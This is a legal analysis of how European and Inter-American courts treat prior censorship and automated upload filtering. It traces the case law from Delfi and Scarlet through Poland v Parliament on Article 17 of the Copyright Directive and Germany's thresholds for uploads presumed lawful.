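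*OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* concerned three opposition news sites that Russia blocked in 2014, without a court order, over alleged calls to join unauthorised protests. The authorities did not tell two of the publishers which pages were unlawful, so those publishers could not remove the pages and get their sites restored. The European Court of Human Rights said that a block on lawful content "can never be an automatic consequence" of a narrower blocking measure, and that indiscriminate blocking is arbitrary when it cuts off lawful sites as a side effect.

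These safeguards overlap with those in *Freedman* but are less exact, because the European Court of Human Rights has set no fixed timetable and generally examines a country's procedure as a whole. But the court applies Article 10 to penalties as well as restraints, so the distinction between the two matters less than it did in *Alexander*. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court found that Russia had violated Article 10 by imposing fines and other penalties on Google over YouTube content, partly because penalties of that size were likely to have a chilling effect.

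### Stricter bans in the Americas, Germany and Poland

The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most Latin American countries but not the United States, is much stricter on paper. Article 13 forbids prior censorship and permits only liability that is defined by law and imposed after publication. The exception is public entertainment, which a state may censor in advance solely to control access by children and adolescents. The article also forbids indirect restrictions, including the abuse of private controls over the means of communication.

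The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied this rule in *Olmedo Bustos v. Chile* (2001). Chile's film board had banned Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ* in 1988. The board approved it for adults eight years later, but a group of lawyers sued in the name of Jesus Christ, the Catholic Church and themselves. Chilean judges restored the ban, holding that the film attacked Christ's honour. The Inter-American Court ruled that the ban was prior censorship, even though a court had imposed it after a hearing, and that protecting someone's honour did not excuse it. The court also ordered Chile to change its law, and Chile removed film censorship from its constitution later that year.

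Germany's constitution is just as direct: "There shall be no censorship." German courts allow no exceptions to this ban, but they interpret it narrowly. In a 1972 case about imported films, the Federal Constitutional Court defined censorship as a system in which an official must inspect and approve a work before its release. Under this definition, the ban does not cover punishment after publication, a private company's decision to reject a work, or an ordinary injunction against a particular publication. The Chilean judges' order would probably not count as censorship either. Lawyers can argue that a statute requiring platforms to check every upload recreates this system with a company in the official's place, but the court's definition assumes a public authority.

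Poland's constitution explicitly prohibits "preventive censorship of the means of social communication" and the licensing of the press, though it allows the state to license broadcasters. This ban was already in place when the Polish government challenged Article 17.

### When the Strasbourg court has accepted filtering

The Strasbourg court has been more tolerant when a state penalises someone for leaving hate speech online. Delfi, a large Estonian news site, published an article in 2006 about a ferry company that had damaged ice roads to the islands. About twenty of the 185 reader comments threatened or abused the company's main shareholder. Delfi had a filter that deleted comments containing certain obscene words, and it removed other comments when someone complained. It took down the abusive comments on the day the shareholder's lawyers wrote, but they had been online for six weeks. Estonian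 courts awarded him about €320.

In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights voted 15 to 2 to uphold an award of damages against the news site Delfi over its readers' comments. The court considered many of the comments clearly unlawful and noted that the site's word filter had missed them. It held that a commercial news site that invited comments could reasonably be required to remove such material without delay, even before anyone complained. The majority denied that this was private censorship. The two dissenters argued that a site could meet this duty only by monitoring everything its readers posted, and they expected publishers to delete too much or close their comment sections.

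The court limited *Delfi* to large professional news sites and then, in *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary* (2016), ruled for two Hungarian site operators whose readers had posted vulgar comments that did not incite hatred. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), however, it accepted liability for someone outside the news business. French courts had fined Julien Sanchez, a politician, for failing to promptly remove other people's comments attacking Muslims from his Facebook page, and the Strasbourg court accepted the conviction by 13 votes to 4. The majority thought at least some moderation after posting, or some filtering beforehand, was desirable to find clearly unlawful comments quickly.

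Delfi and Sanchez offer only limited support for filters. Both concerned penalties for comments that readers had already seen and that the court considered plainly unlawful. Neither case included evidence that a filter had blocked a lawful comment, so the judges did not have to decide how many such errors Article 10 allows.

### The EU's ban on general monitoring

The Court of Justice approached filtering through the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a statute about online business. The directive shields hosts, companies that store material for their users, from liability for unlawful material they do not know about, provided that they act quickly once they learn of it. Article 15 of the directive banned any general obligation on internet intermediaries "to monitor the information which they transmit or store". *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2021), an advisory opinion on Article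 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, quotes the text. The ban is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *When Hosting Becomes Doing*).

The directive does not define general monitoring. Kornelius, in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*, points to the directive's preamble, which allows monitoring "in a specific case" and suggests that states may expect hosts to take reasonable care. Most of the later cases concern the line between general and specific monitoring.

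SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers, tested it first. Its members' music was circulating on peer-to-peer networks, in which users send files directly to each other. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet, an internet provider, to make it impossible for customers to exchange this music. To obey, Scarlet would have needed a filter that could:

1. find the peer-to-peer files in all its customers' traffic;
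2. recognise the files that contained SABAM's music;
3. decide which of them customers were sharing unlawfully;
4. block those.

In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law forbids ordering an internet provider, Scarlet, to filter all its customers' communications as a preventive measure, for an unlimited time and entirely at its own expense. Because the filter would have examined everything, it amounted to general monitoring.

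The Court also relied on fundamental rights. Copyright holders have a right to their property, but national courts must balance it fairly against the rights of others. Having to pay for a complicated, permanent system would have seriously limited Scarlet's freedom to run its business. The filter would have processed customers' internet addresses, which are personal data. It might also have blocked lawful files, because whether someone may share a song depends partly on copyright exceptions, which differ between member states, and on whether the song is in the public domain in a given country. The Court inferred this risk from the nature of copyright law and had no error rate for a real filter.

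SABAM brought a similar claim against Netlog, a social network, asking a Belgian court to make it stop users from sharing the society's music and films on their profiles. A social network stores its users' files, so it can inspect them more easily than an internet provider can, but the Court still reached the same result. It repeated its earlier ruling almost word for word, as Agence Europe's *Court confirms its opposition to internet data filtering* (2012) noted.

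The Court was more willing to accept narrower orders. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), it allowed an order requiring an Austrian internet provider to block a named website that offered pirated films. The provider had to target the block strictly so that customers could still reach lawful information, and national law had to let those customers challenge the block in court. The *Scarlet* judgment had not mentioned a right for users to bring such a challenge.

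### Identical and equivalent posts

In 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Green party and added a comment calling its chair, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". Austrian judges considered the comment defamatory and ordered Facebook to stop publishing her photograph with the same words or words of equivalent meaning. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether such an order was compatible with the ban on general monitoring.

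The Court of Justice of the European Union held in October 2019 that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one it has found unlawful, whoever posts them. The order may also cover equivalent posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. For these, the order must identify the relevant elements, such as the name of the person and the circumstances, and the differences must not be so great that the host has to assess the post independently. The host can then rely on automated search tools. According to the Court's *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook* (2019), such an order can have worldwide effect, within the limits of international law.

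The Court reasoned that a judge had already decided what was unlawful, so Facebook only had to find more of it. A copy of the insult with a spelling mistake would be easy to match. A new post claiming that Glawischnig-Piesczek had taken bribes would not be equivalent, because someone would have to work out whether it was defamatory, and perhaps whether it was true. American courts that allow injunctions against repeating a proven defamation make a similar distinction.

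The weakness of this approach is that identical words can be lawful in another context. A newspaper might quote the insult to report on the lawsuit, or Glawischnig-Piesczek's supporters might repeat it to criticise it. Daphne Keller, writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2019), pointed out that the court interpreted only the e-Commerce Directive and did not discuss when a filter is compatible with the Charter. If an order is lawful only when it spares the host from having to judge content, a court also seems unable to require employees to review and correct the filter's decisions, so users may lose that protection.

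### Platforms that should have done more

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) arose under the law that applied before Article 17. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando over medical textbooks. Germany's highest civil court asked whether the platforms themselves infringed copyright when their users uploaded such material. No court had ordered a filter in either case.

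The Court of Justice held that a platform does not infringe merely because it knows generally that some uploads are unlawful. It can be responsible if it learns of a particular unlawful file and does not promptly remove it. It can also be responsible if it knows or should know that its users are generally sharing protected works unlawfully, but does not introduce the technical measures a reasonably diligent operator would use to combat this "credibly and effectively". YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted recordings counted in its favour.

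This put pressure on platforms to filter, but left them to choose how. The Court eased that pressure by holding that using recognition technology does not by itself remove a platform's protection as a host. It also required a complaint to contain enough information for the platform to see, without detailed legal analysis, that the file is unlawful and that removing it is compatible with freedom of expression. A platform therefore does not have to resolve every difficult claim of quotation or parody on its own. Still, a company that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to install a filter, and the Court did not say what share of lawful files a filter could acceptably block.

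### Checking advertisements before publication

In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, deleted the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award, ruling that Russmedia was only a host.

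The woman appealed again, and the Court of Justice decided the case in December 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court treated Russmedia as a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that the company shared responsibility for why and how the data were used. One reason was that Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, alter and pass on whatever users posted. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had urged the Court to look at what Russmedia actually did and disregard contract terms the company never used.

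The judgment requires online marketplaces to act before publication, not only after a complaint. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also try to stop other sites from copying advertisements that contain such data.

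Russmedia could not rely on the e-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts, because the Directive does not limit duties under data protection law. The Court added that these checks could not be classed as general monitoring. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the Court did not explain why. A company can compare uploads with a database of known child abuse images and look only for matches, but sensitive data can take almost any form, so a company may have to scan every advertisement for it.

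Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. In Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), Michael FitzGerald expects European courts to prefer a narrow reading, limited to marketplaces or to harmful sexual content, and platforms to fear a broad one. Keller took the broad view, arguing that almost any complaint about a post that mentions a person can be reframed as a data protection claim. FitzGerald adds that even the narrow reading is hard to apply, because a platform can hardly find harmful sexual advertisements without checking the others too. The Court wanted earlier checks because, by the time the woman complained, deleting the advertisement from one site could no longer undo the damage. But the Court did not consider how many lawful advertisements a marketplace might refuse in order to avoid similar claims.

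### Specific orders and blanket ones

Apart from *Russmedia*, the EU cases on orders follow a fairly clear rule. An order is allowed if it identifies the unlawful material closely enough for the company to find it without deciding what is lawful, but not if the company must examine everything and make that decision itself. An order can be "specific" even if the company has to scan every post, because the term describes what the company is looking for. Facebook, for example, might have to run every new post through a search tool to find copies of one insult. Kornelius observes that before 2019 the Court's wording suggested that any duty to monitor all information was forbidden.

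The Court applied the rule again in June 2026, in *Coyote System*. French authorities can forbid a navigation app from passing on users' messages about certain police checks, for a limited time and in a limited area. According to Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, the Court held that this did not involve general monitoring. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, explains that the Court relied on *Glawischnig-Piesczek* because automated tools can identify the messages covered by an order. An app can block a message by its time and place, without judging whether it is otherwise lawful.

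The same judgment may reduce the number of companies that benefit from the ban on general monitoring. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026) explains that a service loses its protection as a host if it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order it passes on users' information. Baneke and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Court also denied that protection to Google for YouTube channels with which it shares revenue after examining their content. The ban covers only companies acting as intermediaries, so a company that doesn't count as one may lose both its protection as a host and its protection from general monitoring duties.

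*Russmedia* fits the rule poorly. No judge has decided in advance which advertisements are unlawful, so the company has to recognise sensitive data, work out whom they concern and decide whether that person has consented. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* ruled out that kind of independent assessment. The Court could say that the duty is specific because it covers only sensitive data in advertisements, and that it follows from Russmedia's own use of the data. A marketplace might also meet part of the duty without a content filter, for instance by checking the identity of everyone who advertises in certain categories, but this would miss sensitive advertisements posted under "furniture" and make anonymous advertising difficult. The judgment is better understood as an exception for data protection, and later cases will have to determine its limits.

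## What did Poland v Parliament require of upload filters?

In *Poland v Parliament*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld Article 17 of the copyright directive, which makes upload filters necessary, because the article also protects lawful uploads. Lawyers still disagree about how a platform can filter uploads and protect lawful ones at the same time.

### How Article 17 works

According to Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the Court, the music industry complained from 2015 that YouTube and similar services earned a lot from advertising but paid far less for music than streaming services such as Spotify. Some platforms refused to take out licences, arguing that the law did not require them to. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a law that explicitly required platforms to use content-recognition tools. After protests and heavy lobbying, legislators removed the references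 to those tools and adopted a rewritten version in April 2019. Six member states, including Poland, voted against it.

Article 17 applies to services that store large amounts of copyright material uploaded by users, give the public access to it, and organise and promote it for profit. It does not cover non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces or personal cloud storage. Under Article 17(1), a platform that shows a user's upload is itself communicating the work to the public, so it needs the copyright holder's permission. Article 17(3) removes the protection that hosts normally have. But copyright holders may refuse permission, and no platform could reach an agreement with all of them. Article 17(4) therefore offers a defence. A platform is not liable for an unlicensed upload if it can show that it:

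- (a) made its best efforts to obtain permission;
- (b) made its best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep specific works off its service once copyright holders had given it the relevant and necessary information about them;
- (c) acted quickly to remove a work after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and made its best efforts to prevent future uploads of it.

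Poland objected to (b) and to the second half of (c). Hosts already had to remove unlawful material after a notice, but these duties require platforms to stop it from appearing. Young services with a small turnover have lighter duties, and under Article 17(5) a platform's duties depend partly on its size and the cost of the available tools.

Other parts of Article 17 protect users. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and copyright holders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and every member state must let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche (roughly, creative imitation). Article 17(8) rules out general monitoring. Article 17(9) gives users a complaint procedure with human review, and access to the courts.

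Suppose someone records a parody over a song's original backing track and uploads the video. The record company has already given the song to the platform, which stores a digital fingerprint of it, a compact description of its distinctive features. The platform checks the upload against its stored fingerprints and finds a match. Saugmandsgaard Øe noted that such tools can recognise a few seconds of a recording, but "detect content and not copyright infringements". The match shows that the video contains the backing track, but not whether it is a lawful parody. Article 17(4) gives the platform a reason to block the video, but Article 17(7) forbids blocking it if it is lawful. In doubtful cases he expected platforms to block, because that is easier than defending someone else's parody against the record company.

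### Poland's argument

Poland sued the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in May 2019. It asked the Court to annul the two filtering duties or, if the Court could not separate them from the rest, the whole of Article 17.

Poland argued that a platform can keep particular works off its service only by checking every upload, which requires automatic filters. Platforms would therefore use algorithms to determine what was unlawful before anyone had seen it, and would block some lawful material. Saugmandsgaard Øe quotes Poland's description of this as "general and automated preventive censorship".

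Poland argued that checking every upload in advance destroyed the essence of free expression, which no aim can justify under the Charter. It also argued that the restriction was disproportionate, because Article 17 gave platforms "carte blanche" by not telling them how to filter, and because a complaint might succeed only after people had lost interest in the upload. Poland thought licensing and removal after a notice would protect copyright holders well enough.

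The Parliament and the Council denied that they had restricted anything. Article 17 does not mention filters, and they suggested that platforms might develop "innovative solutions" instead. If a platform chose to filter, they argued, that was a private company's decision about what to host. The Council added that no platform had to use the defence in Article 17(4).

France and Spain supported the Parliament and the Council but read Article 17 as Poland did. They thought that platforms should first block everything that matched a protected work, and that users with a lawful purpose could then complain. They considered this system acceptable, although Poland considered it unlawful. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission argued instead that platforms had to respect lawful uses when the filter ran as well as afterwards.

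### Why the EU was responsible for the filters

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (26 April 2022), the CJEU would not consider the two filtering duties by themselves, because removing them would make Article 17 a very different law, much more favourable to platforms (paragraphs 20 and 21). The Court therefore had to judge the whole article, including its protections for users.

The Court then accepted much of Poland's description. In practice, Article 17(4) requires platforms to review uploads before publication whenever copyright holders have supplied the necessary information (paragraph 53). Depending on the number of files and the type of work, platforms must use automatic tools. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to these tools (paragraph 54). Saugmandsgaard Øe cites an estimate that YouTube would need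 roughly 70,000 full-time employees to watch the 432,000 hours of video uploaded each day.

The Court held that this filtering limits freedom of expression (paragraph 55) and that the EU's legislators are responsible for the limitation because it follows directly from the liability rule they wrote (paragraph 56).

Saugmandsgaard Øe wrote that a platform may set its own content rules and filter uploads to enforce them without any public authority interfering with expression. He viewed a filter installed to satisfy Article 17(4) differently, even if the platform's own terms already ban infringing uploads. Because a platform cannot license everything, it needs the Article 17(4) defence to avoid a disproportionate risk of liability. He concluded that a threat of liability combined with an exemption is as effective as a direct order to filter, and that courts should treat them alike (points 82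 to 87 of his opinion).

American law separates prior restraint from later punishment more sharply, since *Alexander* does not treat a severe penalty as a prior restraint. The CJEU considered what the threat of liability would make platforms do, then applied the European standard for prior restraints.

### How Article 17 passed the Charter's tests

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Court also required clear and precise rules with minimum safeguards, and said the need for safeguards is greater when the process is automated (paragraph 67). Citing *Yıldırım*, it added that prior restraints are not forbidden as such but need "a particularly tight legal framework" (paragraph 68).

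Article 17 met the first condition. It does not specify what platforms must do, but the Court accepted the open wording because technology changes and because a platform's freedom to run its business may require letting it choose its methods (paragraphs 72 to 75).

The Court relied on the difference between Article 17(4), which requires only best efforts, and Article 17(7), which "prescribes a specific result", that lawful uploads remain available (paragraph 78). It reasoned that a law requiring that result could not permit measures that destroy the essence of lawful users' freedom of expression.

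Saugmandsgaard Øe reached the same conclusion by considering what platforms had to search for. He thought a duty to search all uploads for any kind of illegal material would destroy the essence of the right, but a duty to search them for particular works identified in advance would not (points 104 to 115). His test would be easier to apply to other filtering laws than the Court's reasoning, because it depends on the task given to the filter, while the Court's reasoning depends on a rule about results that a filter may fail to achieve.

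On proportionality, the Court agreed that Poland's alternative would restrict expression less, but found that it would also protect copyright less effectively (paragraph 83). The Court still had to decide whether the restriction burdened users too heavily, and it listed six safeguards to explain why it did not.

### The six safeguards

The first requirement is that filters must not block lawful material. According to the CJEU, Article 17 sets "a clear and precise limit" by excluding "measures which filter and block lawful content when uploading" (paragraph 85). The limit covers measures that platforms choose as well as those that states require. In paragraph 86 the Court repeated the rule from its 2012 judgment on the social network Netlog that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content and could therefore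 block lawful communications.

The word "adequately" in that rule allows some errors, although a literal reading would prohibit every filter, since any filter might make a mistake. Paragraph 93 also provides for cases where a platform wrongly blocks something despite the other safeguards. The Court did not say how many errors would be too many.

The second safeguard concerns copyright exceptions. Before 2019, EU law let each country decide whether to have exceptions for quotation and parody. Article 17(7) makes them compulsory for uploads to these platforms, and the Court said that exceptions give users rights (paragraph 87). Platforms must mention the exceptions in their terms and conditions (paragraph 88). Saugmandsgaard Øe inferred that a platform could no longer use its terms to exclude parody, or agree with a record company that an allegation of infringement alone justified blocking.

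Third, a platform is liable under the two filtering duties only if the copyright holder has first supplied the relevant and necessary information. Without it, the platform has no reason to block the work (paragraph 89). This protects uploads that use works nobody has asked the platform to block. It does not help a parodist whose backing track is already in the database, or prevent a company from supplying wrong information, for example by claiming a public-domain recording.

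The fourth safeguard is the ban on general monitoring. The Court drew on *Glawischnig-Piesczek* to hold that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make an "independent assessment" of whether it was unlawful, taking account of any copyright exceptions (paragraph 90). Some infringing uploads will therefore stay online until the copyright holder sends a notice that meets the standard set in *YouTube and Cyando* (paragraph 91). The Court accepted this, noting that copyright is not an absolute right (paragraph 92).

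Fifth, users must be able to complain when a platform blocks or removes their uploads. The platform must deal with complaints without undue delay and have a person review them, and copyright holders must justify their requests for blocking (paragraph 94). Member states must also give users access to a judge and an impartial way to settle disputes out of court (paragraph 95).

Finally, Article 17(10) requires the Commission to organise discussions between platforms, copyright holders and users' organisations, and then to issue guidance. It must take special account of fundamental rights, and users' organisations must receive adequate information about how platforms apply the filtering duties (paragraphs 96 and 97). Outsiders need that information to find out how often a filter makes mistakes, though the safeguard does little for a user whose video has just been blocked. The CJEU's press release,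 *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), describes the other five safeguards but omits this one.

*Freedman* required the censor to go to court. Under Article 17, a platform can block an upload without going to court, and the user has to bring any challenge.

### What may a filter block?

Saugmandsgaard Øe's opinion of July 2021 had been more definite. He argued that the law could require platforms to block material only if a court had already found it illegal or its illegality was "manifest", meaning obvious without knowing the context (point 198). He wrote that platforms generally lack the expertise to settle difficult copyright questions, and that a company facing heavy liability is not independent enough to judge them fairly.

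For copyright, he limited advance blocking to two kinds of upload, identical and equivalent (points 201 and 202). Identical uploads reproduce a protected work without adding anything. Equivalent uploads change the work so little that the public would not distinguish them from the original, such as a film with its image reversed to evade the filter. In both cases, infringement is so likely that the platform can block first and leave the user to prove otherwise, perhaps by producing a licence.

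Anything more doubtful should go online, including short extracts in longer videos and works that transform the original. The copyright holder can then send a notice explaining why no exception applies, and go to court if the question is too difficult for the platform. The Advocate General concluded that the EU's legislators had considered it worse to block lawful material than to let some unlawful material through (point 207).

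To put this into practice, he suggested setting match thresholds and letting users flag an upload as lawful (point 211). Suppose one upload contains 115 minutes of a two-hour film, and a ten-minute review contains 40 seconds of it. A threshold between those amounts would block the near-complete copy and publish the review. But a threshold would work badly for the parodist, whose video contains the whole backing track. The audio match might be almost complete even though no listener would confuse the parody with the original song. If she could flag the video as a parody, an employee would check whether the parody exception was clearly unavailable or could reasonably apply.

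He accepted that a filter could make a negligible number of false positives. If the available technology could not avoid a significant rate of false positives for some type of work, platforms should not use automatic filters for it (point 214). He also thought that platforms and copyright holders should not set the thresholds by themselves. The process should be transparent, and public authorities should supervise it.

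The Court did not expressly adopt "manifest" as its test. In paragraph 85 it cited the parts of the opinion that require platforms to respect lawful uses when they filter, but not the parts that limit blocking to manifest infringements. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*, published on the day of the judgment, noted that the Court had given no concrete guidance on manifest infringements.

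Many readers nonetheless think the judgment leads to the same limit. In *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais points out that the large platforms have admitted their tools cannot assess context. If a filter cannot recognise parody, and the law cannot require the platform to make an independent assessment, only obvious infringements remain for the filter to block. The legal scholar Frosio also reads the judgment as limiting advance blocking to manifest infringement.

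This is probably the best reading, at least of what a state may require. It is less clear how the judgment applies to a platform that blocks more widely on its own initiative, because paragraph 90 covers only legal requirements. Paragraph 85 would still apply if the platform was blocking uploads to meet its duties under Article 17.

### Is it enough to restore an upload later?

France and Spain feared that even one unlawful copy could irreparably harm copyright holders, because files spread quickly online. They preferred to block every match and correct mistakes afterwards.

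Saugmandsgaard Øe replied that delay can also do irreparable harm to users. People look for a video about current events for only a few days, so restoring it later may achieve little. Many users would never complain, because they do not know enough copyright law to be sure they are right. If they had to justify every lawful use, some would stop making such videos (points 187 and 188). He also noted that in the earlier judgments against SABAM, the Court had rejected filters without considering whether users could appeal.

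The Court agreed that complaints are not enough, though it did not discuss the French and Spanish position at length. It described the complaint procedures as "additional" to the protections in Article 17(7) and (8), for cases where a platform blocks lawful material "notwithstanding" those protections (paragraph 93). Martin Senftleben, another copyright scholar, argues from this wording in Wolters Kluwer's *The Meaning of “Additional” in the Poland ruling of the Court* that something must already have protected the upload before the platform blocked it. As long as filters cannot reliably distinguish piracy from parody, he argues, users must be able to flag lawful uploads so that they appear immediately. He says national law must require both flagging and a complaint procedure, and he cites Germany's statute as an example of a law that provides for flagging.

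The judgment clearly supports the first part of Senftleben's argument, but it is less clear that platforms must offer flagging, which the Court never mentioned. A platform that automatically blocked only near-complete copies might protect most lawful uploads without asking users anything, although it could still block the parody over a full backing track.

Eleonora Rosati, in The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), agrees that a state cannot order platforms to block everything first and rely on complaints to restore lawful uploads. But she disputes much of what Senftleben and others infer from this. In her view, the Court required a fair balance between users, copyright holders and platforms, which does not require filters to be error-free. She also argues that countries should copy Article 17 into national law almost word for word. Statutes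 that add categories of "presumed" lawful use, such as Germany's and Austria's, breach EU law, she says, because they change the compromise that legislators reached.

Rosati's main example is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with works supplied by copyright holders. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of its claims in the first half of 2021, and won more than 60% of those disputes. She takes these figures to show a slight margin of error in a system that is balanced overall. Quintais uses figures from the same YouTube report, which he gives as more than 700 million claims with 0.5% disputed, as evidence that people seldom use complaint procedures.

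Those percentages imply about 3.5 million disputes in six months, with uploaders winning at least 2.1 million of them. Some of the claims they defeated may not have blocked a video, because a copyright holder can instead take the video's advertising revenue or track its audience. The figures also omit wrong claims that users accept because they are unsure of the law or do not want the trouble, so the low dispute rate does not show that errors are rare. To calculate a false positive rate, researchers would need to know how many lawful uploads Content ID checked and how many of those it blocked.

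Rosati also relies on cases involving The Pirate Bay, a site for finding pirated files, and the file-hosting service Uploaded. The Court was willing to hold their operators responsible for infringement even though perhaps 4 to 10% of the files were lawful. These cases are a weak guide to what filters may do on YouTube, because a court has much stronger reason to accept some damage to lawful files when most of a service's files are unlawful. But they support her narrower point, which Saugmandsgaard Øe also accepted, that the Court has never demanded perfect accuracy.

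### Who has to make the filters work?

Critics of the judgment think the Court upheld Article 17 by assuming a solution that nobody had yet found. O'Sullivan (2022), in *Poland, the CDSM and the Court of Justice*, argues that the existence of safeguards is no evidence that they work. The Court found that Article 17 respects the essence of free expression because it contains safeguards, but did not explain how much filtering would compromise that essence. It left member states to work out how the safeguards should operate.

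Complaints need human review "without undue delay", and O'Sullivan is particularly concerned that the Court did not say how long a platform may take. He finds it ironic that supporters of filters consider removing unlawful uploads after a notice too slow, yet a user whose lawful upload has been blocked must wait for a similar process. It is hard to set one deadline for everyone, because a video's value may depend on that week's news. The model law in *Freedman*, however, set its deadlines in days.

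*What happens next with upload filters in the EU*, published by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reports that the law professor Martin Husovec questioned whether platforms could apply filters in the ideal way the Court prescribed. Article 17 requires filters wherever no alternative exists but forbids filters that cannot adequately recognise lawful uploads. A platform can avoid this conflict by blocking only near-complete copies. If copyright holders then claim that it has not made its best efforts, a court will have to decide whether it did enough.

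The Court's approach is defensible. Poland had challenged the directive itself, not a national statute or a particular filter, so the judges had no error rates or complaint records to examine. EU courts also try to interpret a law so that it remains valid (paragraph 70). Paragraph 71 leaves open later challenges to national laws and platforms' measures, and paragraph 99 requires national authorities and courts to interpret the rules in line with fundamental rights. A German or Spanish judge could therefore find a specific filter unlawful even though Article 17 is valid.

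This defence works better for technical details than for the basic choice between blocking and publishing a doubtful upload. Saugmandsgaard Øe argued that when EU legislation itself restricts a right, legislators must define the substance of the safeguards and cannot leave that to states or companies (point 151). He thought Article 17 passed this test because he read it as requiring platforms to publish whenever an exception could reasonably apply. The Court upheld the law without stating that rule as plainly. It also left the acceptable error rate and the deadline for complaints undecided, so a user who wants to challenge a filter may first have to convince a national court of what the standard is.

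## How were the upload-filter safeguards put into practice, and did they work?

Germany turned the rule that filters must not block lawful uploads into thresholds that software can check, and it requires platforms to keep uploads that meet those thresholds online during any dispute. The European Commission and several other member states left platforms more discretion over what to block. It is hard to tell whether these measures reduced over-blocking, because platforms publish the number of claims and complaints they handle but not the share of lawful material their filters block.

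### Germany's presumption

Germany's platform copyright law of May 2021 works around filters' inability to recognise parody. It uses features a machine can measure, such as length, to decide which uploads must appear first and be argued about later. GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) reproduces the German text. The law presumes that an upload is lawful if:

- it contains less than half of the work it borrows from (a picture may appear whole);
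- it combines the borrowed part with other material;
- the borrowed part is "minor", or the user has flagged the use as lawful.

A use is minor only if it stays within fixed limits and is either non-commercial or earns an insignificant amount. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *In copyright reform Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* (2020) describes an earlier draft with more generous limits.

| Borrowed material | 2020 draft | 2021 law |
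|---|---|---|
| Film or sound | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Text | 1,000 characters | 160 characters |
| Image | 250 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes |

The draft would also have made uses below its limits lawful through a new copyright exception, with payment for creators. The final law only presumes that these uses are lawful, so a ten-second clip can still infringe copyright. The platform has to show the clip until someone has examined whether it does.

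Longer extracts are usually presumed lawful only if the user flags them. If the filter is about to block one, the platform must tell the user that a copyright holder has asked for the block, explain that the use needs a legal basis such as quotation or parody, and let the user flag it as lawful. If the platform wants to block a video that is already online, perhaps because a record company has just added the song to the database, the video is presumed lawful for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the user time to respond.

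The platform must notify the copyright holder as soon as it publishes a presumed lawful upload. *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2021) explains that a copyright holder who disagrees has to use the complaint procedure, and that the upload normally stays online until a person has reviewed it. The statute gives the platform one week to decide.

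The law also weakens the platform's financial reason for blocking doubtful uploads. A platform is not liable for an upload presumed lawful during the complaint procedure, and afterwards it owes damages only if it mishandled the complaint. A court can still order it to take the upload down. In return, the platform must pay creators for these uses.

Users carry more of the risk. The law shields them from liability during a complaint if their use was minor, but not if they relied on a flag. Users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly also temporarily lose the option to flag. These rules might lead a cautious person not to flag a legitimate parody.

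### One upload, step by step

Consider again the ten-minute review that contains 40 seconds of a two-hour film. In Germany it would go through these steps:

1. The filter matches the extract with the film's fingerprint. At 40 seconds, the extract is too long to be minor.
2. The platform tells the reviewer that the film company wants it blocked, and she flags it as a quotation.
3. The review now meets all three conditions, since 40 seconds is far less than half the film and the rest is her own commentary. The platform publishes it and notifies the film company.
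4. If the company complains, it must give reasons. The reviewer can reply, and an impartial person decides within a week.

The company can get the review taken down sooner only if it is a "trusted" copyright holder. It must have an employee look at the review and then declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the review online would seriously damage the film's earnings. The platform must then block the review until it decides the complaint. A company that repeatedly makes false declarations temporarily loses this power.

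The reviewer would not have needed the flag if her extract had lasted only 12 seconds and the video had earned no income. If the extract had come from a live football match, the presumption might not have protected her until the broadcast ended, because the law lets holders of live rights opt out of it for that period.

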